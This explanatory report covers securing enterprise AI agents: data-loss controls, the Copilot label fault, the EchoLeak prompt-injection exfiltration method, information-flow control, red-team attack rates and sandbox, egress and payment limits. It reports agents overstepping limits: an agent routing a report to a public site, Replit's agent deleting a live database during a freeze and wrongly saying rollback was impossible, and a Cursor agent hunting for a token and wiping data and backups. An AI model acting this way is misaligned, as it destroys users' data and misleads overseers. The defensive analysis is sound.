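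A company can again monitor the data it sends to outside models by routing all requests through its own gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes such a gateway at a payments company. If an application handles sensitive data, the gateway checks each prompt with pattern rules and an internal detection model before sending it to the provider. Each application has its own policy, because a false alarm does more harm in some than in others. The paper says that these checks reduce exposure but can't guarantee catching every sensitive value, and that their accuracy varies with the type of data. The gateway also can't check an agent that an employee connects directly to a provider.

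### Warnings that no person reads

Many DLP rules show a warning because a block would stop too much legitimate work. If an agent sends mail through an API, the warning may never appear.

The mail tool could return the warning to the model as text. The model might then stop, but it might also reword the message or try a different tool, much as Claude tried a public site when it couldn't upload a report to an internal drive. The control therefore needs to either block an agent's transfer or ask a person whether to allow it. The question should name the source of the answer, such as a memo labelled Confidential. Otherwise, the analyst has no more reason to hesitate than before.

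### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

If the agent's software uses labels to stop the agent from reading sensitive documents, DLP doesn't need to recognise reworded text from them. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's emails and documents, offers a DLP rule of this kind. A company chooses a label, and Copilot should leave out the content of anything with that label.

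Customers first reported on 21 January 2026 that the rule wasn't working. According to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in advisory CW1226324 of 3 February, saying it let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected, though a sent reply presumably includes the earlier messages in its thread.

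Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and, as of the 10th, expected to finish by the 24th. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* notes that Microsoft had not said how many organisations the fault affected. A support site for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England carried Microsoft's notice. According to TahawulTech, the NHS told BBC News that the contents of any processed emails stayed with the people who wrote them, and that the fault had not exposed patient information.

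The fault was in the code that enforced the rule, not in the emails' labels or the customers' setup. Mailbox permissions still worked, so employees could get summaries only of emails they could already open. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*, quotes Microsoft as saying that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* says that Copilot read the emails "without proper authorization". Both are accurate because the employee had permission to read the emails and Copilot did not. The permissions kept one employee's drafts from reaching another, so TechRepublic's remark that "none of it mattered" goes too far.

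Customers could configure the rule but couldn't inspect or repair the code that enforced it. Their settings looked correct throughout, so they could discover the fault only from Copilot's behaviour. Office365ITPros observes that a labelled email in Sent Items seems an easy case to test before release. Customers can run the same test by putting a labelled message about an invented project in every folder and regularly asking the assistant about it. When Office365ITPros asked about such a message after the fix, Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

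Office365ITPros also recommends a setting that hides whole document sites from Copilot, which is useful, but Microsoft's code enforces that setting too. A company should therefore keep its most secret documents where the agent's account has no permission to open them. The fault shows the risk of relying on a single check that only the vendor can see. It doesn't show that vendors enforce labels badly in general, and a customer's own software would have faults as well.

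### EchoLeak

The Copilot fault didn't need an attacker, but EchoLeak, an earlier flaw in the same product, could have let one steal data. Aim Security found it and published an account in June 2025. An outsider could email an employee instructions meant for Copilot, a form of prompt injection. If the employee later asked Copilot a question to which the email seemed relevant, Copilot could read the email along with internal documents. The instructions could then make Copilot put internal data in a web address. The employee's browser contacted that address automatically, so the employee didn't have to click on anything.

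Microsoft listed the flaw as CVE-2025-32711 and described it as command injection that could let an unauthorised attacker disclose information. It fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected.

A DLP tool that inspects attachments would not have detected this transfer, because the data would have left in a web request from the employee's own browser. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) cites other attacks in which malicious attachments or forwarded emails led to data theft. Restricting outside destinations would help against such attacks, but the company would still have to decide which information may go to allowed destinations.

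### Labels that follow the information

Information-flow control (IFC) attaches labels to the information an agent handles, not just to files. When the model writes something new, ordinary software labels it based on everything the model received. Rewording doesn't remove the label, because the label is not part of the text.

A label can be a list of permitted readers. Let *R(x)* be the people who may read *x*. If an agent uses *x* and *y* to produce *z*, then

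*R(z)* = *R(x)* ∩ *R(y)*

Suppose only the director, the treasurer and the analyst may read the merger memo, while the whole finance department may read the budget. Only those three people may read an answer that draws on both. When the agent tries to email the answer, the software checks the recipients against this list, *R(z)*, as it would check the members of a shared channel. The consultant is not on the list, so the software blocks the email, even though it contains no text from the memo.

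This check works only if the agent sends the email. If the analyst copies the answer from the screen into a new message, the label is lost unless the company's other software transfers it too.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a second kind of label to stop prompt injection. The label marks data from outside sources, and anything the agent derives from it, as untrusted. The software allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The model may still follow an injected instruction, but the software blocks the action or refers it to a person.

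The paper's rule for sending data is less strict than a DLP team might want. It allows a message if every recipient may read the content or if the decision to send it came from trusted data alone. If the analyst tells the agent to email the Larkfield answer to the consultant, and the agent has read only internal documents, the message goes out even if the consultant isn't allowed to read it. The rule stops attackers from using the agent to leak data, but it doesn't stop employees from carelessly leaking it. To use IFC for data loss prevention, a company would have to check every time that all recipients may read the content, which would block more legitimate messages.

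Reading a single outside email would make the agent's whole context untrusted. To avoid this, two IFC systems, CaMeL and FIDES, can keep outside content out of the planning model's context by storing it in variables. The planning model can pass a variable to a tool or have a separate, isolated model extract something from it, such as a date. This works well when the plan doesn't depend on the content, but if a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the planning model has to read those tasks to plan them.

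### The cost in completed tasks and approvals

Earlier information-flow control (IFC) systems reduced agents' task completion by up to 30% on the AgentDojo test tasks. Kolluri and colleagues consider the comparison with unprotected agents unfair because the protected agents had to finish without human help, while the unprotected ones took actions that a real company would want someone to approve.

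They therefore also counted approvals. Their own agent, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES by showing the model the labels and rules in advance. The table gives their results with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The agent without IFC needed approval for every consequential action, while the others needed it only when an action broke a rule.

| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Approvals needed across all completed tasks |
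|---|---|---|
| No IFC | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic IFC | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

IFC can therefore save work for a company that would otherwise have someone approve every consequential action. Much of Prudentia's saving comes from asking a person to approve the source of the tasks instead of each action, so a harmless email that lists ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. But that approval also covers anything hidden in the email, so the person has to read it carefully. With the o4-mini model, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2% against 75.7%.

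By design, no attack can succeed in this test if the labels and rules are correct and people refuse malicious requests. On a separate set of browser tasks, attackers diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website, and never diverted Prudentia. Prudentia needed no approvals in these tasks, but they were easy for IFC because they involved only commenting or voting on posts. The models tested are older than the ones companies use now, and newer models may plan around the restrictions better.

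Another test provides less evidence about the value of the rules. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own IFC system on 105 attacks in a simulated workplace chat. Both systems resisted every attack, even without any policies enforced. Separating the planning model from outside content may have been enough protection, or the attacks may have been too weak.

### When everything ends up secret

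Each time an agent combines sources, the list of people allowed to read the result stays the same or gets shorter. Suppose the agent reads the merger memo, keeps it in memory, and later drafts an invitation to the staff party. The software can't determine whether the memo influenced the invitation, so it gives the invitation the memo's label and blocks it from being sent to the staff. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion and warns that it defeats the purpose of tracking labels.

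Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how far a better arrangement of agents could reduce the share of tool calls that introduce a secret label or run under one. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 calls each, divided the calls among agents and marked some as sensitive. With five agents and four sensitive calls, sending all messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points compared with an ideal arrangement, because the coordinator picked up labels from all the other agents.

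Letting all agents contact each other directly worked as well as the ideal arrangement, but it gives the company more connections to monitor. Five agents have 10 possible connections, while 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. But even in the ideal arrangement, some harmless calls ended up with secret labels, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that companies also need a safe way to remove labels. The simulation used no language models, and its tasks were random, so the percentages may not carry over to real work.

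Software can also check which sources the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by measuring how strongly the model's internal attention connects the output to each input. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that had influenced an output, the tool correctly ruled out 44% to 66% of the inputs that had not. It takes at most 0.2 seconds per call.

This has limited benefit because only 12% to 14% of the inputs in the sample of real programs had no influence. Out of 100 labelled inputs, the tool would correctly clear about seven and wrongly clear about one. The 1% rate also holds only when new calls resemble those used to set up the tool, and an attacker could write text that differs from them.

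*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about its sources, so that small traces matter less. But the amount of information is a poor guide to its sensitivity. Whether the company is buying Larkfield is one bit of information, but a share trader might pay more for it than for the rest of the memo that contains it.

That leaves people to decide when to remove a label, a step security researchers call declassification. For example, the finance director could release a summary once the deal is public. Kolluri and colleagues designed their agent to ask about each message rather than request a general release of private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation. This is safer but gives people more approval requests to read.

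### Using DLP with agents now

Companies were having trouble with DLP even when agents were not counted separately. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Of those whose organisations had lost data, 16% said DLP blocked their most significant incident before the data left. The survey's sponsor is a DLP vendor that calls existing products broken, and the question favours its argument because a company whose DLP stopped every leak might not report any data loss. These problems are less likely to explain why only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data their organisation sent to generative AI tools.

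A company can apply the main idea of IFC without adopting a research system. It could give each agent session the strictest label of anything the agent has read, and have a gateway check that label against the recipient whenever the agent sends something. This would stop the agent from emailing the Larkfield answer to the consultant. It would also block some harmless messages, so the company should start a new session with an empty memory for each task and give the merger team its own agent.

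Such a check works only if documents are labelled. If the finance director forgets to label the memo, the session has no restriction to pass on. Classification therefore matters more with agents than it did with employees, who might recognise a merger plan as secret without a label. The company should classify a document store before connecting an agent to it.

Pattern matching is still useful for data that a thief needs exactly, such as API keys and card numbers. An agent has to send this data unchanged or in a reversible encoding, and the gateway can search for exact copies and common encodings. Document fingerprints can catch an agent that attaches or quotes a protected document, but not one that summarises it.

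Warnings still make sense when an employee sends the agent's work, if the warning shows which labelled sources the agent used. When the agent sends the work on its own, a rule has to block the transfer or a person has to decide whether to allow it.

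## Awareness training and its counterpart for agents

A DLP warning helps only if the person who reads it knows what to do. Companies try to teach this through awareness training, which usually comes in two forms. One is a yearly online course with videos and a quiz. The other is embedded training, in which the company sends its staff simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page explaining which warning signs they missed.

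### How well training works on people

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of embedded training at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The 19,789 full-time employees in the trial each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. Four groups saw a lesson when they clicked. The lesson was either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and its content was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. A control group saw only an error page.

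On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. The yearly course showed no clear benefit, because employees who had just completed it clicked about as often as those overdue for it.

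One likely reason is that people barely look at the lessons. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later than those who received one but didn't finish it. People who finish lessons may already be more careful, but Ho and colleagues suspect that the exercise itself helped, since finishing a page of tips brought no such benefit.

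*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested mandatory courses on 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company. Neither a lecture nor a lecture with exercises significantly changed how many people clicked or reported the phishing email. The untrained group had only 462 people, too few to reliably reveal an effect as small as 1.7 points, so the two studies don't contradict each other. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), based on a 15-month experiment with more than 14,000 employees, found that embedded training could make people more likely to fall for phishing.

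Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues disagree in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). They studied about 1,300 employees at 20 companies with the same owner. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to finish a short course before returning to work. The share of these emails that led to an unsafe action fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

The study had no untrained group, and the emails varied from month to month. Some fooled nobody and one fooled 36% of its recipients, so easier emails could explain part of the fall. Tóth and colleagues also point out that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again. But an employee with a constant 5% chance of failing each email and five emails still to come would have a 77% chance of not failing again, even without learning anything. Mandatory lessons may still work better than optional ones, because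 employees can't close the page after ten seconds.

Companies that judge security training by quiz scores can overestimate its effect, because knowledge improves more easily than behaviour. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*. Training improved knowledge, attitudes and similar predictors of behaviour by 1.02 standard deviations, a large effect. The estimate for behaviour itself was 0.36 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80, so the true effect could be zero.

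*A Systematic Review of Residual Risk in Cybersecurity Awareness Training* (Nutulapati, 2026) covered 26 studies and rated all six game-based programmes with behavioural results as strong. For phishing tests, however, "strong" meant that at most 10% of people failed after training, regardless of how many had failed before. By that standard, the untrained group at UC San Diego Health would have been rated strong on five of the ten emails.

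Awareness training was thus already a weak control before companies had agents, so we can't say that agents broke it. The evidence is better for having employees report suspicious messages. Lain and colleagues found that these reports revealed new phishing campaigns quickly, that the security team could handle the volume, and that employees kept reporting over long periods. Rozema and Davis compared the times of reports and clicks for each email and training group. In 36% to 55% of these combinations of email and group, depending on the training, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked on it.

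### Why an agent can't take the course

An employee who falls for a simulated phishing email may remember the embarrassment a month later. A language model doesn't learn from its work in this way, because ordinary use doesn't change its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. If a clerk tells the invoice agent that a message was a trick, the agent can take this into account for the rest of the session, since the remark is part of the text the model receives. The next session starts without the remark unless someone has stored it.

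| Where someone can store the lesson | Who can do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model's parameters | The developer, or a company that runs and retrains its own model | Customers who rent a model can't do it |
| The agent's standing instructions | The company | The model may follow the attacker's text anyway |
| The agent's memory | The user or the agent's software | An attacker may plant a false lesson there |

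If the company adds a line to the invoice agent's standing instructions telling it to treat text in invoices only as information, all fifty copies receive it at once, whereas some employees may skip a training course. But the model may still follow the attacker's text instead of that line.

An agent's memory is a design choice. Kim and colleagues describe agents with no memory, agents that keep it for one session and agents that keep it across sessions. Memory that lasts across sessions can preserve an attack as well as a lesson. If a hidden instruction in a message gets the invoice agent to remember that a certain bank account is always safe, the agent may act on this weeks after the company has deleted the message.

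### How developers train models against planted instructions

The closest equivalent to a phishing course for an agent is training by the model's developer. An automated tool attacks the model during practice tasks, for example by hiding instructions in an email that the model has to summarise. The developer collects the attacks that work and retrains the model on them, rewarding it when it does the user's task and ignores the planted instructions. Retraining changes the model's parameters, so its effect carries over to every later session.

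Training a model on more practice attacks doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment by researchers at three universities in Canada, China and Sweden. They used two attack tools on a small model, Qwen3-4B, and retrained a separate copy on each tool's successful attacks. They then tested both copies with three attacks that weren't used to train either one.

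| Tool that supplied the training attacks | Successful attacks collected | Test tasks hijacked by the best new attack |
|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 7,132 | 19 of 40 |
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence here and in two of the other three setups. The researchers' explanation is that once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it keeps repeating it in different words, so the model practises against a few ideas thousands of times. The test was small, and the 40 tasks were ones where simple attacks had already succeeded against the original model. But it gives customers a reason to ask vendors how many different techniques their test attacks used, rather than rely on a total in the thousands.

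The same researchers built a system, PIPETTE, that rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the model to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, existing attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on a public set of agent tasks. Attackers that could revise their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 65% of the tasks that contained no attack, compared with 62% before, so the training didn't make it overly cautious, which is a known side effect of such methods.

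A company that rents its model has no part in this training. It can't see which attacks the developer used or add the ones its own staff have found, and an update may suddenly change the model's resistance to attacks. The company can choose between models, test each new version on its own tasks and delay an update that does worse.

Customers have more influence over the second part of the defence, screening what the agent reads. A company can run a screening tool at its own gateway whichever model it rents. In Claude Code, Anthropic checks web pages, files and tool results for attempts to take over the agent. If something looks suspicious, the software adds a warning to the text the model receives. The model then decides what to do and may misjudge. Other tools, such as PromptGuard, discard a suspicious email, which stops the attack but may also remove information the agent needs for its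 task.

### What red teams achieve now

In July 2026 Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested several models in Claude Code and in OpenAI's Codex. It tried each of 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times, for 720 attempts per setup. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of sensitive data.

| Model and mode | Successful attempts |
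|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

Auto mode and Auto-review are the two products' automated permission checkers. Auto-review cut the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol by more than two-thirds. The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without a checker, so this test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

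If the 720 attempts on one model had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. But ten attempts at the same scenario are hardly independent, and zero successes across 72 scenarios are compatible with a rate of up to about 4%. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to the models in the test. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection, which left out safeguards built into both companies' browser products. OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

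An attacker who adapts an attack to the product can succeed much more often. In late August, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. This is compatible with Trajectory Labs' result, because a fixed set of attacks can miss a weakness that a skilled person finds by looking. PromptArmor's benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in reporting high success rates, as Anthropic has an interest in reporting low ones for its own models.

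*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models from 2025. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include the failed attempts that came before a successful attack. Participants eventually hijacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. For a company facing a patient attacker, the share of scenarios is more relevant than the rate per attempt. However, participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack, which real attackers usually can't.

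Attack success rates go out of date quickly. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Articles about agent security still quote success rates from 2024 or early 2025. Those rates show that the weakness is an old one, but not how often an attack on a current product would succeed.

### A hundred employees and a hundred copies

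If a phishing message reaches 100 employees, and each independently has a 5% chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If training lowered each person's chance by 1.7 points, to 3.3%, the chance that at least one falls for it would still be 96.5%. A small average improvement therefore does little for a company that a single stolen login can harm.

But about 95 of the 100 employees don't fall for the message, and any of them could report it, though most won't. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated phishing campaigns among 19,341 university employees, who clicked on 12.5% of the emails and reported only 5.6%. Even so, if each of 100 people independently had a 5.6% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 99.7%. A single report can be enough for the security team to delete the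 message from every mailbox.

Now suppose the message reaches 100 copies of one agent, with the same model and instructions, and the attack has a 5% chance of working on that model. In the extreme case, all the copies react the same way.

| | 100 independent employees | 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that at least one is fooled | 99.4% | 5% |
| Chance that all are fooled | Practically zero | 5% |
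| Who could report the message | About 95 people | No copy, unless someone built it to report |

On most days the company is better off with copies of the agent because none of them fails, but when one does fail, they all do. An attacker can make such a failure more likely by buying access to the same product and practising until an attack works.

Real cases lie between the two columns. Employees aren't fully independent, since a message about their holidays tempts many of them at once, and copies of a model aren't fully alike, because their output is partly random and they work on different tasks. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. An attack like that would hijack about 50 or more of the 100 copies, still far more than the five employees.

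Using a second model to check the first reduces this shared risk only partly. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. A company that adds a second model should therefore choose one that resists attacks well, not just one that differs from the first.

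Agents' failure to report planted instructions is easier to fix. An agent may ignore a planted instruction and finish its task without reporting it, which leaves the malicious document in place for the next agent. *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, measures both how often an agent resists the planted instruction and how often it explicitly flags it. Companies choosing an agent should ask for both figures.

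Reporting shouldn't depend on the agent alone, because a hijacked agent may give no sign that it has been hijacked. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final answer also hid what had happened. The screening tool at the gateway can send the alert instead, with the name and source of the suspicious document. The security team can then block that document for every agent and warn the employees who received it.

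### The Binance theft

Attackers still have good reason to deceive people. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the hackers prepared for months, and their methods included holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

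The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new part of the hack was the AI tool, which belonged to Binance rather than the attacker. The other steps needed no AI.

Segal's reading fits the reported facts, though they come largely from the victim's own investigation. It also suggests why a company can't treat the deception of staff and the hijacking of agents as separate problems with separate budgets. A deceived employee may have access to an agent, which may in turn have access to systems the employee never uses. A yearly video about misspelt web addresses would not prepare staff well for deception through a convincing job interview.

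### What to teach employees now

Many companies can't drop awareness training because regulations require it. Rozema and Davis mention American health-privacy law, among other rules. Companies can use some of the training time to cover the decisions employees now make about agents, which few phishing courses were designed to address.

Employees first need to know what they may delegate. An agent can reasonably match invoices to purchase orders, but it should not accept a new contract, even if it has the permissions to do so. Employees should also learn not to let an agent read messages from strangers when it also has access to confidential files and can send data out. To summarize emails from unknown senders, for example, they can use a session with no access to confidential merger files. Employees remain responsible for the work they delegate, so training should cover what to check before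 passing it on.

Connecting a tool deserves its own lesson because it takes one click and the access may last for months. The Drift theft is a good example, since the customers' staff did nothing that looked careless when they approved the connection. Employees should learn to use the company's list of approved tools, read which permissions a tool requests and remove connections they no longer need. They should never enter a login code that someone else sent them.

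A short routine for approving an agent's actions is more useful than general advice to be careful. The employee checks the action, the account or file, and the destination, and refuses if the request omits any of them. If the destination is new, the employee confirms it by calling a phone number the company already has, not one from the invoice. The routine works only if approval requests are rare.

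Reporting should take up more of the course than it usually does. Employees need one place to report both suspicious messages and strange behaviour by an agent, such as a payment nobody requested or an answer that includes a stranger's salary. They should stop the agent, note the time and the task, and keep the document it was reading, because the document may contain the attack. The company should promise not to punish people for reporting their own mistakes. An employee who expects trouble for connecting the wrong tool may disconnect it without telling anyone, and a stolen token may keep working.

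Hydari and colleagues found that people who clicked on one simulated email and saw its lesson were 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more likely to click on the next. Lessons that explicitly encouraged reporting, or that explained how the email had played on emotions and mental shortcuts, largely removed this effect. Lessons that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email made it slightly worse. The university hadn't assigned the lesson designs at random, so the comparison is only suggestive.

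The evidence on phishing suggests that lessons about agents will have modest results too. A large company could test this by giving the course to a random half of its staff first, then comparing how often each half connects an unapproved tool or approves a planted request. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed about 2,100 people per group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A company with 300 employees is too small to run such a test, and would probably gain more by blocking unapproved connections than by perfecting the lesson about them.

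## Isolation, outbound limits and safeguards at the affected system

Several older controls limit what a machine can reach or what a system will accept, so they don't depend on anyone's judgement, memory or habits. They have the same effect on an employee who clicks the wrong button, an agent that follows an attacker's instructions and an agent that oversteps its task to get the work done.

### Limits on where an agent runs

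A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can use only the files, tools and connections that an administrator has allowed. If the invoice agent's sandbox contains only the March invoices, the agent can't delete the payroll folder. A clerk working in the same sandbox couldn't delete it either. OpenAI warns that an agent's harness doesn't provide this isolation by itself. The harness may refuse some commands, but the laptop, server or container it runs on determines what the agent can reach.

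Network segmentation divides a company's network into zones and blocks most traffic between them, which limits how far an attacker can spread. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical company whose agent sorts support tickets. An attacker takes over a scheduling component connected to that agent, then moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. If billing had its own zone, the support agent's machine couldn't connect to it, whatever passwords the attacker had.

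Egress control limits which outside destinations a system can send data to. The strict version blocks everything except a short list, and Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default. The invoice agent might need to reach only the bank, the tax authority and the model provider. If it follows hidden instructions in an invoice to send the supplier list to an unknown server, the connection fails.

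Egress control is weaker when an allowed destination accepts almost anything. An agent allowed to use a public code-sharing site can publish a confidential file there, and an agent allowed to send email can write to a stranger. For such destinations, the company also has to check the account or recipient, for example with the labels used in information-flow control.

### Limits at the system an action affects

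OpenAI advises companies to place each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. The invoice agent might reach the payment system through the tool gateway, a browser or a script it has written. A limit in the payment system covers all three routes, including the two that a limit in the gateway would miss.

A payment threshold rejects or holds any payment above a fixed sum. It still works for agents, but many companies chose their thresholds with human speed in mind. If the threshold is €10,000, an agent could make 200 payments of €8,000 in an hour and move €1.6 million without exceeding it. The company therefore also needs a daily limit on total payments, shared by all copies of the agent. If each of fifty copies had its own daily limit of €20,000, together they could still pay out €1 million a day.

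The payment system can enforce separation of duties by requiring different accounts to start and approve a payment, but two accounts no longer guarantee two independent decisions. If a clerk prepares a payment and the clerk's own agent approves it, one person is responsible for both steps. The system should therefore also check that different people are responsible for the two accounts.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving agents separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. They also suggest having several agents jointly approve moderate-risk actions, and adding a human approver for high-risk ones. Approval by agents that share a model is a poor substitute for approval by two employees, because the same planted text may mislead all the agents.

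Software companies protect their code in a similar way. A branch is a separate line of work on a program, and the live product usually comes from one main branch. If that branch is protected, the server accepts a change to it only after the required tests have passed and another developer has approved it. Neither a hurried developer nor a hijacked agent can skip these steps, provided that neither can switch the protection off.

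Backups let a company undo a deletion, whatever caused it, but only if the account that deleted the data can't also delete the backup.

### Reach and remaining harm

OpenAI proposes three measures for comparing agents before a company deploys them. They might look like this for an invoice agent with the limits described above.

| OpenAI's measure | Meaning | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact | Invoices, supplier records, the payment system and three outside addresses |
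| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible with the controls in force | Wrong payments to known suppliers, and invoices sent to the wrong one of the three addresses |
| Maximum completed effect | The worst result the agent can produce before another independent decision | €20,000 in wrong payments in a day |

The last measure is the most useful for setting limits, because it doesn't require estimating how likely the agent is to go wrong. Zhou and Zhang similarly recommend that researchers testing access controls examine both what an agent did and which unauthorised effects it could still have caused. If an agent holds a password that can delete the customer database, months without an accident don't reduce the possible loss.

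Companies can also use the measures to identify permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Access to customer records and permission to send email are each manageable, but an agent with both can disclose the records. OpenAI therefore wants companies to test combinations of tools as well as each tool alone.

### A coding agent reads a planted instruction

OpenAI applies these ideas to the case of a developer who asks an agent to fix a bug in a private code repository. The agent may read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but it may not put code into the live product. Planted text in the repository contains instructions to install an unapproved dependency (outside code that the program would rely on) and disable a security test.

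If the agent obeys the planted text, the repository's dependency policy rejects the new package and its other rules block the change to the test. The agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it. It may waste time or propose a harmful change, but nothing harmful reaches the product. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence, and the outcome here doesn't depend on the model recognising the planted text.

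If a repository requires only that all existing tests pass, an agent can meet that requirement by deleting a test that fails. The repository should therefore require the security test by name, and require the security team's approval for any change to that test.

Repository rules also apply too late to protect the machine the agent works on, because a package can run code as soon as the agent installs it, before anyone considers a merge. The sandbox has to contain that code, and egress control has to stop it from sending data out. A company can also limit the agent to packages from an internal collection that the company's security team has checked.

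### Two deleted databases

Companies have learned the value of such limits from accidents. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit. According to SaaStr, the agent deleted the application's live database after nine days of work. The database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

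Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but nothing in Replit's system enforced the freeze. Lemkin also hadn't realised that the agent was developing the application on the database that held the live data. If the agent had been using a separate copy for development, the same command would have destroyed only test data.

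The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post reproduced by LatestLY. SaaStr calls the agent's answer a deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have been wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", as The Stack reports, and said the company was starting to separate development and live databases automatically. According to Fortune (2025), Replit also improved its rollback system and was developing a mode in which the agent can only plan.

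A similar accident in April 2026 was harder to undo. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane, the founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, describes how an agent deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted the data. The agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. According to Botcrawl, it ran into a problem with a credential, searched files unrelated to its task and found a Railway token. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* lists three gaps that Crane found in the safeguards: the token worked outside the test environment, Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data.

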